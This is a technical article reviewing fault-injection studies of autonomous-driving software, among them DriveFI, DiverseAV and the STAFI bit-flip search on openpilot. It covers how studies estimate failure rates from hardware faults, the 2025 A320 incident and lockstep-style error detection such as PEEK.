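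Nascimento and colleagues simulated a car crossing an intersection with only one description of the surrounding traffic. About 1 in 100 baseline runs ended in a collision. Deleting a crossing vehicle from the description multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds multiplied them by 1.8. Some of these errors lasted for the whole run, far longer than an ordinary calculation error, so the car often had no correct frame in which to recover.

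## What random faults do to the whole vehicle

When researchers overwrite a module's output, they choose the faulty value themselves. Jha and colleagues also flipped bits in the results of randomly chosen instructions and watched how the car behaved. These tests give a better idea of how often a transient fault endangers a moving vehicle.

### 2,400 GPU faults in everyday traffic

In the 2019 DriveFI tests, Jha and colleagues ran 800 GPU fault injections in each of three motorway scenarios, with NVIDIA's DriveAV driving the car. The scenarios represented common driving situations. The car never changed lanes, and no vehicle followed it.

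About 46 of the 2,400 faults (1.9%) silently corrupted the actuation commands. About 176 (7.35%) caused detectable uncorrectable errors (DUEs), 61% of them crashes and 39% hangs. No fault led to a hazard. The car's closest distances to other vehicles and its deviations from the lane centre looked much the same as in the fault-free "golden" runs.

The car had plenty of room in these tests. In the motorway scenario the paper reports in detail, a run counted as hazardous only if an error shortened the gap to the vehicle ahead by more than 14 metres.

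Jha and colleagues report a figure of 0.02% for misclassified objects, but its denominator is unclear. It cannot be the 2,400 runs, because 0.02% of 2,400 is less than one. They also report that 2% of the misclassifications lasted for more than one frame, which would require at least 50 misclassifications. The denominator could be camera frames. At 500 frames per run, the tests produced 1.2 million frames, so 0.02% would be 240 frames, and 2% of those would be about five.

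Some misclassifications lasted up to eight frames, even though new sensor data kept arriving. The software had probably stored incorrect data, perhaps in its record of a tracked object.

### Faults during an emergency

For the DiverseAV paper of 2022, Jha and colleagues tested random faults in situations that leave a car much less room:

- **Lead slowdown:** The car follows another vehicle at a distance of 25 metres, and that vehicle brakes hard.
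- **Cut-in:** A vehicle approaches from behind in the left lane and pulls in just ahead. The car has no rear camera, so it gets little warning.
- **Front accident:** A vehicle in the next lane merges into the vehicle ahead. Both stop, and the car has to stop behind them.

The driving agent, Sensorimotor, was also quite different from DriveAV. In Sensorimotor, a neural network takes images from three front cameras and outputs four points on the path ahead. Conventional software, including a PID controller, turns these points into steering, throttle and brake commands.

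The table shows the results for transient faults that took effect. Path deviations are those of at least 2 metres without an accident.

| Processor and scenario | Active faults | Crashes or hangs | Accidents | Path deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, lead slowdown | 500 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| GPU, cut-in | 500 | 46 | 0 | 2 |
| GPU, front accident | 500 | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| **GPU, total** | **1,500** | **125** | **2** | **4** |
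| CPU, lead slowdown | 413 | 171 | 0 | 0 |
| CPU, cut-in | 203 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| CPU, front accident | 452 | 199 | 0 | 0 |
| **CPU, total** | **1,068** | **440** | **0** | **0** |

On the GPU, 8.3% of faults crashed or hung the software and 0.4% made the car unsafe. On the CPU, 41.2% of faults caused a crash or hang, and none made the car unsafe.

Jha and colleagues explain that Sensorimotor uses the CPU mainly to load and set up the program, while the GPU does most of the calculations that determine where the car goes. The result may not apply to a stack such as Autoware, which runs much of its planning and control code on the CPU. The evidence for a difference between CPU and GPU faults is also limited, because all six unsafe runs would have been GPU runs about 4% of the time even if the two kinds of fault were equally dangerous.

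Some of the six faults probably corrupted a stored value and affected many commands, because one wrong command would have changed the car's motion too little to move it 2 metres off its path. The cameras sent images 40 times a second, so an error in a single command would have lasted 25 milliseconds. Even braking at 8 m/s² for that long would slow the car by only 0.2 m/s.

The DiverseAV tests may understate this danger for an ordinary car, which has a single driving agent. DiverseAV runs two copies of the agent, which take turns processing the camera images and controlling the car. If a fault corrupts a stored value in one copy, the other still sends correct commands every second time.

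### Permanent faults in the same scenarios

Permanent faults, which corrupted every result of one type of instruction, were more harmful:

| Type of fault | Runs | Crashes or hangs | Accidents | Path deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, GPU | 1,500 | 8.3% | 2 | 4 |
| Permanent, GPU | 1,539 | 16.0% | 17 | 14 |
| Transient, CPU | 1,068 | 41.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent, CPU | 1,179 | 72.9% | 0 | 0 |

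About 2% of the permanent GPU faults made the car unsafe, five times the share for transient faults. This is consistent with the earlier estimates, in which an error becomes much more dangerous the longer it lasts.

The comparison is only approximate, because Jha and colleagues selected the two kinds of fault differently. They chose instructions for transient faults at random from all those executed, so common types came up more often. They tested permanent GPU faults in each of 171 instruction types three times per scenario, however often the software used that type. Three accidents could therefore come from repeating the same fault three times.

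Accidents with permanent and transient faults also happened in different scenarios. Of the 17 accidents with permanent faults, 14 happened in the cut-in scenario and none in the front-accident scenario. Both accidents with transient faults happened in the front-accident scenario, but two accidents are too few to show which scenario is most dangerous for transient faults.

### Why the results differ

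GPU faults crashed or hung the software at similar rates in DriveFI (7.35%) and DiverseAV (8.3%), and the difference could be chance. But DriveFI reported no hazards, while DiverseAV reported six unsafe runs. Several differences between the tests could explain this contrast.

| | DriveFI GPU tests (2019) | DiverseAV tests (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Two cameras and a lidar | Three front cameras, GPS and motion sensors |
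| Driving software | Modular stack with sensor fusion and tracking | One neural network with a PID controller, run as two alternating copies |
| Traffic | Everyday motorway driving | Three emergencies |
| Sensor rate | 7.5 Hz | 40 Hz, or 20 Hz for each copy |
| Unsafe outcome | Less than 1 m from the obstacle ahead, or more than 0.80 m from the lane centre | Accident, or at least 2 m from the average path |

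DriveAV can compare camera data with lidar data and has a separate network that detects free road. Sensorimotor has neither lidar nor that network, so an error in its path is less likely to conflict with other data. The driving scenarios probably mattered at least as much, because the same error is more dangerous when another vehicle has just cut in.

DiverseAV received new images more than five times as often as DriveFI, which should have made brief errors less harmful, so the difference in loop rate cannot explain the result.

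The definitions of harm explain part of the difference. DiverseAV counted it as harm when a car fell 2 metres behind its usual position, even if the car was safe there, but DriveFI would not have. Under DriveFI's definition, both DiverseAV accidents would presumably still count, but some or all of the four path deviations might not. The share of unsafe runs would then be between 0.13% and 0.4%.

Researchers could separate these causes by running both stacks in the same scenarios, with the same injector and the same definition of harm.

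### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Yu and colleagues ran the most comparable recent tests, using an NVIDIA Jetson board. A single fault in the control module made the car fail in 9.33% of sharp turns, more than 20 times the share of unsafe runs in DiverseAV.

Yu and colleagues aimed their faults at the control module, which seems a more likely reason for this high figure than normal failures of the driving stack. According to Yuan and Kurdahi, the same platform completed all its sharp turns even with 1% of the camera frames missing. DiverseAV selected instructions at random from the whole program, so it would rarely have hit the short calculation that produces the commands. The 9.33% is the risk once a fault has hit the controller, while the 0.4% is an average over all the agent's GPU work.

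The 9.33% may also include control-software crashes, which the DiverseAV tests counted separately on the assumption that a backup system would take over.

The 2026 openpilot study *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* compares its targeted search with random faults. The simulated car started 50 metres behind another vehicle at 35 miles an hour (56 km/h). It then drove through a curve, approached a vehicle that slowed down or stopped, or had another vehicle cut in front of it. Between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, the researchers flipped the sign bits of two randomly chosen network weights.

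The car got too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of these runs, compared with none of the fault-free runs. Lane departures stayed at 1%, and there were no accidents. If this test had 400 runs, like the main experiment, 0.5% would be just two runs.

These flips differ from those in DriveFI and DiverseAV because they left the weights wrong for the rest of the drive, which gave each error much more time to do harm. They also differ in affecting only sign bits, so the test is weak evidence of what flipping a random bit in a weight would do.

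In the newer openpilot 0.10.3, the researchers flipped the sign bits of two of the 50 weights they had ranked most influential. The car left its lane in 2.5% of these runs and in none of the runs without faults. Two scenarios with 20 repetitions each make 40 runs, so 2.5% would be a single run.

### From a share of faults to events per year

The share of harmful faults becomes a failure rate when we multiply it by the rate at which faults occur:

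unsafe events per hour = faults per hour that reach live registers × share that make the car unsafe

A live register holds a value that the program will still use. The tests inject errors directly into such values, so the first factor must include only faults that were not masked inside the chip.

Suppose this rate is 1,000 FIT. This is an illustrative figure, not a measurement of any automotive chip. With DiverseAV's share of 0.4%, the result is

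1,000 FIT × 0.004 = 4 FIT

In a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, 4 FIT would mean about 1.5 unsafe events a year.

| Outcome | Share of GPU faults | Rate | Events per year in a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV, accident or path deviation | 0.4% | 4 FIT | 1.5 |
| DiverseAV, accidents only | 0.13% | 1.3 FIT | 0.5 |
| DriveFI, highest hazard rate consistent with no hazards in 2,400 runs | 0.125% | 1.25 FIT | 0.5 |
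| DiverseAV, crash or hang | 8.3% | 83 FIT | 30 |

The results are proportional to the assumed 1,000 FIT, so a true rate of 100 FIT would divide every figure in the last two columns by ten. The assumed rate is also higher than it may look, because it counts only faults that reach a live register. If only 5% of a chip's faults did so, the chip would need a raw rate of 20,000 FIT.

Although 4 FIT is below the 10 FIT target in ISO 26262, this does not show that the chip meets the standard, because the target is for a whole vehicle function. The calculation also leaves out several things:

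- **Stored errors.** The tests did not flip bits in memory or caches. On a chip without ECC, wrong network weights could add many unsafe events.
- **Realistic error patterns.** A real fault can corrupt many bits or parallel threads at once, while most injections change only one or two bits.
- **Differences between instructions.** The tests treat every executed instruction as equally likely to suffer a fault, but some types use more circuitry or take longer than others.
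- **Other processors and permanent faults.** The 0.4% covers only transient faults in the GPU.
- **Ordinary driving.** Jha and colleagues measured the 0.4% in short scenarios built around an emergency, while cars spend most of their time in safer situations.

The last point could change the result more than a hundredfold. Suppose 1% of driving time is as dangerous as the DiverseAV scenarios. Faults during that time would contribute 0.04 FIT. Faults during the other 99% would contribute nothing if they were harmless, but up to 1.24 FIT at the highest hazard rate consistent with DriveFI's results. Further tests of everyday driving would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than further tests of emergencies.

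Software crashes and hangs are about 20 times as common as unsafe runs. At the assumed rate, GPU faults alone would cause 30 of them a year across the million cars. The 4 FIT figure is valid only if the backup system handles all of them safely. If it failed to do so for one in 20, crashes and hangs would cause as many dangerous events as silent corruption.

### Evidence from cars on the road

Investigators could check such estimates against real accidents, but a transient fault is hard to prove afterwards because the chip is undamaged and a restart normally removes the wrong value. Unless the car recorded the error, they may find only a working computer and an unexplained command.

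Test-drive records don't show how often transient faults lead to disengagements, in which the automated system hands over to the human driver or the driver takes over. In the Kayotee paper, Jha and colleagues cite their earlier analysis of reports from California, which attributed up to 36% of disengagements to problems in the computer system. That category doesn't separate out transient faults, so they could have caused anywhere from zero to 36% of disengagements.

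The real accidents mentioned in fault injection papers do not always involve hardware faults. The DriveFI paper describes a fatal Tesla crash in which the vehicle ahead changed lanes and Autopilot accelerated towards another vehicle that it recognised too late. The paper attributes the crash to a design problem in perception and uses it to show what could happen if a hardware fault delayed perception in the same way.

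The openpilot study says that bit flips have already been implicated in real-world incidents, and cites three sources. Two are research papers on deliberate bit-flip attacks, so they are not evidence that random faults have caused accidents. The third is a 2013 EE Times article on a Toyota case about unintended acceleration. That case involved a conventional car, so it cannot show how often faults get through an autonomous driving stack.

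### The Airbus A320 in November 2025

In a well-documented aviation case from 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the US accident investigators' account on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that strong solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on, according to its analysis of the incident. Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States issued emergency orders the same day. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might be affected.

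That computer, the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), helps control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from France's air accident investigation agency, BEA, reports that the nose dropped for about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another.

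Airlines could remove the risk by going back to the previous version of the ELAC software. Radiation flips bits whatever software is running, but the software affects whether a flipped bit is masked. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that the new version added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that it lacked enough protection of its own, but he makes clear that this is a guess.

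Daniels helped develop the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380. The software kept three copies of all critical data so it could detect a corrupted copy, restore it from another, and count the corruptions it found. Similar counters in cars would show how often faults corrupt the protected data, even when the car is unaffected.

The cause of the A320 incident is not settled, and the US investigation was still open in May 2026, when Daniels published his article. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, notes that solar activity was normal that day and suspects a cosmic ray from outside the solar system, according to Newser's *Cosmic Ray From Distant Star Suspected in Jet Emergency*. The US investigators mention the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor but do not name radiation as the cause.

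Even if investigators confirm that radiation was responsible, we cannot estimate the failure rate for cars from this incident. Particle radiation is much stronger at cruising altitude than on the ground, and the aircraft has different computers and backups. But confirmation would show that a transient fault can get past the protections of a certified control system and move a vehicle. The aircraft had far more room to recover than a car usually has. In four to five seconds, a car at 33.5 m/s travels 134 to 168 metres, and a steering error of 0.3 degrees can take it out of its lane in less than one second.

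## Searching for the few faults that cause collisions

Random fault injection is a slow way to find dangerous faults, because a flipped bit usually causes a collision only if it changes a command at a dangerous moment, such as when a pedestrian steps into the road. One frame of full throttle on an empty road, for example, has little effect.

The DriveFI tests on Apollo suggest how rarely the two coincide. Jha and colleagues considered each of DriveFI's 41 fixed corruptions of module outputs in each of the 7,200 camera frames of three town scenarios, giving 295,200 possible faults that each last one frame. A targeted search found 460 that led to a hazard, all in 68 frames.

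If these were the only dangerous faults, choosing faults at random would hit one about every 640 runs, or every four days at nine minutes per run. Within the 68 critical frames, about one fault in six was hazardous, so knowing when to inject a fault saves far more runs than knowing which fault to inject.

### How Bayesian fault injection works

DriveFI's search method, Bayesian fault injection, uses a fast statistical model to predict which faults are worth simulating. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences.

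Jha and colleagues drew the arrows to match the flow of data through the driving stack. The world model and the car's measured state influence the raw commands, which influence the smoothed commands, which influence the car's next state. The network repeats this diagram for three successive time steps, k − 1, k and k + 1. Arrows also connect each step to the next because the car's speed depends on its speed a moment earlier.

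Each variable x follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that influence it:

x ~ N(μ₁p₁ + μ₂p₂ + …, σ)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the values of the influencing variables, μ₁, μ₂ and so on are their weights, and σ is the spread.

Jha and colleagues estimated the weights and spreads from recorded simulations. They recorded fault-free runs, but some variables hardly change in normal driving, so they also injected each type of fault into 20 to 50 randomly chosen frames. They then used the expectation-maximization algorithm to find the values that best fitted the recordings.

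To assess a fault, the method takes one frame of a fault-free run, sets a variable to its faulty value, and removes the arrows leading to that variable. If the arrows stayed, the faulty value would also change the model's estimates of the variable's causes. For example, a high throttle value usually means that the road is clear, so the model might predict that there was no obstacle. With the arrows removed, the obstacle stays where it was, and only the variables that depend on the throttle change.

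The model then predicts the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later. From these, the equations of motion give the new position and stopping distance, and so the predicted safety potential δ̂, the free distance minus the stopping distance. The method keeps the fault f if

δ > 0 and δ̂(f) ≤ 0

The method keeps a fault if the car is safe without it but the model predicts that the car would be unsafe with it. For example, at 33.5 m/s, one frame of unwanted acceleration at 2 m/s² adds about 1.5 metres to the stopping distance. The method would keep this fault if the car had 1 metre to spare and discard it if the car had 20.

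Finally, DriveFI simulates every selected fault in a separate run, because the model is only an approximation. The model uses linear relationships and assumes they stay the same throughout the drive. It also predicts only one step ahead, so it may miss an error that takes several seconds to push the car out of its lane.

### What the search found in Apollo

The search selected 561 faults, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard in simulation. About 95% of these hazards were collisions with a pedestrian, and the rest were lane violations.

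In the first scenario, the search found no faults that caused a collision, because the other vehicles were in another lane and one wrong frame could not move the car into it. In the second, faults were dangerous when a pedestrian first entered the world model and when the car began to brake. The third scenario added turns. Apollo could follow the vehicle ahead when lane markings disappeared, but in a turn with no vehicle to follow, a missing lane became critical.

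The throttle value accounted for 24% of the faults DriveFI selected, the input to the PID controller for 18%, and the obstacle class after sensor fusion for 15%. This broadly agrees with Yuan and Kurdahi's bit-flip tests, in which control faults did the most harm. The percentages also depend on how many of the 41 fault types affect each output, so they do not rank modules by risk. DriveFI never selected 56% of the fault types.

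The effect is surprisingly large. In the third scenario, the fault-free car never came closer than 8.7 metres to an obstacle ahead, but with the selected faults the median closest distance was 0.32 metres. A frame lasts only 0.13 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 2 metres, so the effects must have lasted well beyond the corrupted frame. If a fault deletes a pedestrian, the tracker may need time to pick the pedestrian up again, but this doesn't explain why one wrong throttle value would have such a large effect. Jha and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

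The number of dangerous faults the search missed is also unknown. The simulations exposed its 101 false alarms, but finding missed faults would require simulating the faults it rejected. If the training runs were done once, they could have included at most 2,050 random injections. Even if none of those injections caused a hazard, about 430 of the rejected faults could still be dangerous.

### Checking the 3,690-fold speed-up

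Bayesian fault injection was about 250 times as fast as testing every fault, counting the 4 hours it took to select 561 faults and the 54 hours it took to simulate them. The simulations were needed to determine which of the selected faults were hazardous. Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times because they compare 615 days of exhaustive simulation with the selection time alone.

The 615-day figure also covers only one scenario, with 98,400 faults at nine minutes each, while the 561 selected faults come from three scenarios. Testing all three exhaustively would take 1,845 days. The 4-hour figure, however, does not appear to include the injections used for training. If each of the 41 fault types needed 20 to 50 nine-minute runs, training would add 123 to 308 hours.

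| What the comparison includes | Exhaustive testing | Search | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario, selection only | 14,760 hours | 4 hours | 3,690 |
| One scenario, selection and simulation | 14,760 hours | 58 hours | about 250 |
| Three scenarios, selection and simulation | 44,280 hours | 58 hours | about 760 |
| Three scenarios, with training runs | 44,280 hours | 181 to 366 hours | about 120 to 245 |

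The last row assumes that one set of training runs served all three scenarios. The paper also gives 272 days for exhaustive testing, which works out to about four minutes per run. Using that figure would more than halve every speed-up calculated with nine minutes per run. The search was clearly much faster than exhaustive testing, but probably only by a factor of hundreds.

Exhaustive testing is also a weak baseline, because testing a random sample of faults takes far less time. A random sample finds few of the dangerous faults, but it is enough for an engineer who only wants to estimate how often faults cause hazards.

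### Ranking the weights of a driving network

DriveFI lists 41 ways to corrupt a module's output, but a neural network has far more places where an error can occur. Supercombo, openpilot's network, has 5.8 million 32-bit weights, so a fault could corrupt any of 186 million single bits or 2.9 billion pairs of bits within the same weight.

Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, narrowed the search by ranking the weights. (They give 5.8 billion pairs for Supercombo because they count each pair twice.) Their importance score for a weight w is

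I = (g × w)²

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight changes. The product g × w estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with the same gradient scores only 0.000004.

This score works well for flipped sign bits, which change a weight by twice its value, but less well for exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit of the example's small weight would turn 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶, however low its score.

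Schmedding and colleagues calculated the scores from recorded real-world driving. They then flipped two bits in one weight and let the corrupted network drive a simulated car along a curved road. They tested openpilot and Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research system whose network turns camera images into five points on the path ahead. They counted a hazard when the car left its lane or, for openpilot, followed another vehicle too closely.

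| System | Choice of weight | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | Random | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| LBC | Top 500 | 12% | 12% |
| LBC | Top 50 | 14% | 14% |
| openpilot | Random | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| openpilot | Top 500 | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| openpilot | Top 50 | 22.7% | 0.5% |

Neither system had any hazards in runs without faults. Choosing from the top 50 weights made hazards 2.4 times as common in LBC and almost nine times as common in openpilot.

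Every hazard in LBC became an accident because LBC has no safety checks. Schmedding and colleagues attribute Openpilot's low accident rate to its ability to hand control back to the driver, which means the rate depends on the driver paying attention.

The ranked faults were also harder for openpilot to detect. Errors that make the network's output slightly wrong are harder to catch than errors that make it absurd. The planner raised an alert in 19.8% of runs with faults in random weights, mostly because it could find no feasible path, but in only 4.0% of runs with faults in the top 50 weights.

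Some errors matter only during certain manoeuvres. LBC has separate final layers for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane. In one run, a fault in the left-turn layer moved one of the five path points, so the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall. The same fault would have had no effect on a straight road.

The position of the flipped bits mattered more than their number. In LBC, a single flip in an exponent bit caused more hazards than two or three flips, and a single flip in a fraction bit caused the fewest.

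### STAFI chooses the bits and the moment

STAFI, the method in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)*, adds two steps to this ranking. It searches for individual bits that, when flipped, push the car in a particular direction, and it flips them only at a dangerous moment.

The search starts with the 100 weights that have the highest importance scores. It flips one candidate bit at a time, runs Supercombo on recorded driving data and measures how the predicted path changes. It selects the flip that moves the path furthest forward to cause unwanted acceleration, or furthest sideways to cause unwanted steering, and it can also combine the two criteria. It then repeats the search with that bit already flipped to find a second bit.

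The search tests only the upper 16 bits of each weight, because the harmful flips were mostly in the sign and exponent. Two rounds therefore need about 3,200 trials, compared with 2.9 billion possible pairs of bits within single weights. However, the search can miss two bits that do harm only in combination.

The timing rules come from systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for working out when a control action becomes dangerous. STAFI injects an acceleration fault when the car is approaching the vehicle ahead and the headway time, the gap divided by the car's speed, falls below a threshold such as 2.5 seconds. At 35 miles an hour, 2.5 seconds is a gap of about 39 metres. STAFI injects a steering fault when the car is moving fast enough and close to the lane boundary on the side the fault steers toward.

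The main experiment ran openpilot 0.8.9 in CARLA 400 times, with 20 repetitions of each combination of four driving scenarios and five fault types. The baselines flipped the sign bits of two weights, chosen at random from the whole network, the top 50 or the top 20. The researchers tested each way of choosing bits with both random timing and the timing rules.

| Choice of bits | Timing | Too close to vehicle ahead | Out of lane | Accidents |
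|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Top 50 weights | Random | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| STAFI search | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Random weights | Rules | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Top 50 weights | Rules | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Top 20 weights | Rules | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| STAFI search | Rules | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

The two hazard rates add up to 118.25% for full STAFI and 4% for the best baseline, and the ratio of these sums matches the reported 29.56-fold gain in hazard-level faults. Full STAFI's sum exceeds 100% because some runs had both hazards. The gain reflects the number of hazardous runs, not the number of different faults. If the search returned the same two bits each time for a given fault type, the 400 runs tested only five pairs of bits.

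The baselines were also weak, since none raised the rate of lane departures above the fault-free 1%. Schmedding and colleagues had found hazards in 22.7% of openpilot runs when they flipped bits in the top 50 weights, but they did not restrict the flips to sign bits, and they corrupted the network before the drive began. Some of STAFI's 29.56-fold gain therefore comes from flipping exponent bits, which its baselines could not do.

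The search also worked on openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights. In about 40 runs, depending on how the repetitions were counted, faults chosen to cause acceleration made the car follow too closely in 35%, leave its lane in 50%, and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5%.

### How much timing matters

Most of STAFI's gain came from its choice of bits. With random timing, its two hazard rates added up to 99%, nearly 25 times the sum for the best baseline. The timing rules raised STAFI's sum by about a fifth.

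They also brought hazards on sooner, after 3.64 seconds on average instead of 6.50. But the accident rate rose only from 80.5% to 85.5%, and the separate increases in forward and side collisions are small enough to be due to chance. With the rules, the hazard rates for random and top-50 weights stayed the same, and the rate of close following for top-20 weights fell by half. These results from the STAFI paper do not support its conclusion that the rules helped every method.

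The comparison may understate how much timing matters, because the "random" times all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was moving fast and was close to the vehicle ahead. Times drawn from the whole drive would often have been safer.

An earlier test of timing rules also had mixed results. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, injected faulty sensor data into openpilot. Faults triggered by the rules led to hazards in 35.8% of cases, compared with 29.0% for faults at random times. However, about a third of the planned faults never occurred because the car never met the rules' conditions, so the rules produced fewer hazards in total, 1,316 compared with 1,634 from the same number of planned injections at random times.

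Random faults also lasted until the end of the run, while timed faults stopped as soon as the dangerous condition had passed. The rules raised the hazard rate from 78.3% to 99.8% for false lane positions, but the rate fell from 54.2% to 35.6% for radar readings with random errors.

Timing probably mattered so much in DriveFI and so little in STAFI because their errors last for different lengths of time. A wrong throttle value that lasts one frame does harm only if that frame is critical. A flipped bit in a stored weight persists, so a dangerous moment is likely to arrive while the error is still there. Engineers testing brief calculation errors therefore need to choose carefully when to inject them, while those testing stored errors gain more from choosing which bits to flip.

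### Selected faults and frequencies

These searches show how badly a single fault could turn out, but a high hit rate among selected faults does not measure how often such faults occur. The 82% in DriveFI is the share of alarms that were correct, and STAFI's 85.5% is the share of runs that ended in an accident after the worst available bits were selected. Neither is the probability that a particle strike will cause a collision. The same applies to results from the faults that Hegde and colleagues preselected for their lane-keeping tests.

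Some of the selected errors may be physically rare. For example, DriveFI changed the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6. No single bit flip in a 32-bit floating-point number could cause that change, although an error earlier in the calculation could.

STAFI's double flips raise a similar problem. The usual error-correcting code detects two flipped bits in one memory word but cannot correct them, so a computer with this protection would normally report the error, and the car would not keep driving with an unnoticed wrong weight. If the two bits are in different words, the code corrects both. The published search does not require the bits to be close together, and two independent strikes on exactly those bits are extremely unlikely.

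A broader version of the objection is that hardware faults matter little compared with other problems. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) puts the expected rate of hardware errors at around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, presumably per hour, which would be 10 to 100 FIT. It calls them less important than all other sources of error, such as a badly trained perception network. The rate may well be small compared with that of perception mistakes, but it does not by itself meet a 10 FIT target.

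Defenders of targeted searches can reply that finding a dangerous fault helps engineers protect the system, even if the fault is rare. An engineer who knows that Apollo is vulnerable when a pedestrian first appears can add a check for that moment without knowing how often a fault will occur then. A list of critical weights shows which parts of memory to protect first.

A search can also contribute to a failure rate if researchers weight each result by how often that kind of fault occurs. Suppose that one fault in 1,000 belongs to a group that looks dangerous. Researchers inject 500 faults from this group, of which 400 do harm, and 500 from all the others, of which one does harm. The raw result is 401 harmful faults out of 1,000, or 40%. The weighted result is

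0.001 × 80% + 0.999 × 0.2% = 0.28%

The faults that look harmless contribute more than two thirds of this total because there are so many of them, so the method works only if every possible fault has some chance of being selected. DriveFI's search simulated only the faults it predicted to be critical, and STAFI used only the worst bits it found, so no weighting can turn their published hit rates into a failure rate.

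### Has anyone calculated a rate this way?

Researchers have done so for image classifiers. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, sorted the numbers inside a network into ranges in which a given bit flip has a similar effect. They injected more faults into ranges that were common or whose effects were hard to predict. They then multiplied the failure rate in each range by how often its values occur:

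p̂ = Σₖ Wₖ p̂ₖ

where Wₖ is the share of values in range k and p̂ₖ is the measured share of flips there that change the network's answer.

The method needed 34,934 injections for the activations of a small classifier, ResNet8, instead of the 9.4 million required to test every fault. The researchers also tested every fault, and the estimates stayed within their target margin of error of one percentage point. That margin would be too large for a driving system in which only 0.4% of faults are dangerous, so a targeted search for such rare faults would need a much smaller one.

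A weighted sample does not automatically provide a failure rate. In *ISimDL*, Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023) also directed their injections toward important parts of image classifiers, and they report that this was up to 15 times as precise as random sampling at picking critical faults. That figure measures how well the search works, not how often the network fails.

The closest example for a moving machine comes from robotics. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (Shah, Xue and colleagues, 2021) examines chips that check whether a robot's planned movement would hit something. Such a chip stores the space the robot will pass through. A flipped bit can remove part of that stored space, so the chip fails to detect an obstacle there.

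Shah and colleagues scored each bit by the surface area its flip would expose to obstacles. They grouped bits with equal scores, injected faults into a sample from each group, and averaged the results over all the bits in the chip. They then multiplied this average by the number of bits and the raw fault rate to get a failure rate in FIT. This took about 7 million injections instead of 10 billion, with an error of 2.5%. Uniform sampling could estimate the overall rate with about the same number of injections, but it could not identify the bits that most needed protection.

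Their failure rate counts overlooked obstacles, so it does not account for the chance that the robot would still avoid a collision. No published study appears to have calculated a weighted collision rate for a complete driving stack.

In 2019, Jha and colleagues suggested injecting random hardware faults only into the critical frames their search had found, as a possible first step. If 2% of such faults caused a hazard, the critical frames, which made up 0.94% of the three scenarios, would add about 0.02 percentage points to the overall hazard rate. But researchers would have to test the other frames too. If 3,000 injections there caused no hazard, the true rate in those frames could still be 0.1%, or five times the contribution from the critical ones.

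## Catching errors before they reach the actuators

A check close to the processor can detect an error within microseconds, but it also flags errors that the driving software would have masked. Checking the final commands instead avoids this, because only unmasked errors reach them, but leaves less time to respond. Engineers have also tried checks at several points in between.

### Lockstep processors

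In lockstep, two processor cores run the same program and a comparator checks that their output signals match in every clock cycle. A fault in one core causes a mismatch as soon as it changes an output, even by one low-order bit. Lockstep does not detect errors in anything the two cores share. If both read a trajectory that a GPU calculated wrongly, they will output the same wrong steering angle.

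*PEEK* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that lockstep takes more than twice the area and power of a single core. Manufacturers use it in small processors, such as Renesas's RH850 and Arm's Cortex-R52. The overhead is much greater for large cores that execute instructions out of order to save time, and the long wires needed to compare the cores' outputs limit their clock speed.

The PEEK design replaces the second large core with four small ones. The large core runs the program in short segments and records its registers at the start and end of each one, along with every value it reads from or writes to memory. A small core then repeats the segment from the recorded starting point and compares the results. The small cores work on different segments at the same time, which lets them keep up with the faster large core.

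PEEK needs 27% more area and 29% more power than an unprotected core, and programs ran about 2% slower. With only two small cores, the slowdown was 61%. Earlier designs of this kind did not check the operating system's code. Wang and colleagues found that this kept fault coverage below the 97% required for ASIL C, even in programs that use the operating system little.

Researchers tested PEEK by injecting 50,000 to 100,000 faults per program into a gate-level model of the large core. PEEK detected more than 65% of the faults, usually within 1 to 2 microseconds. The hardware masked about 30%, and fewer than 2% crashed the system before PEEK detected them. PEEK protects only the CPU, but most of the neural networks run on the GPU.

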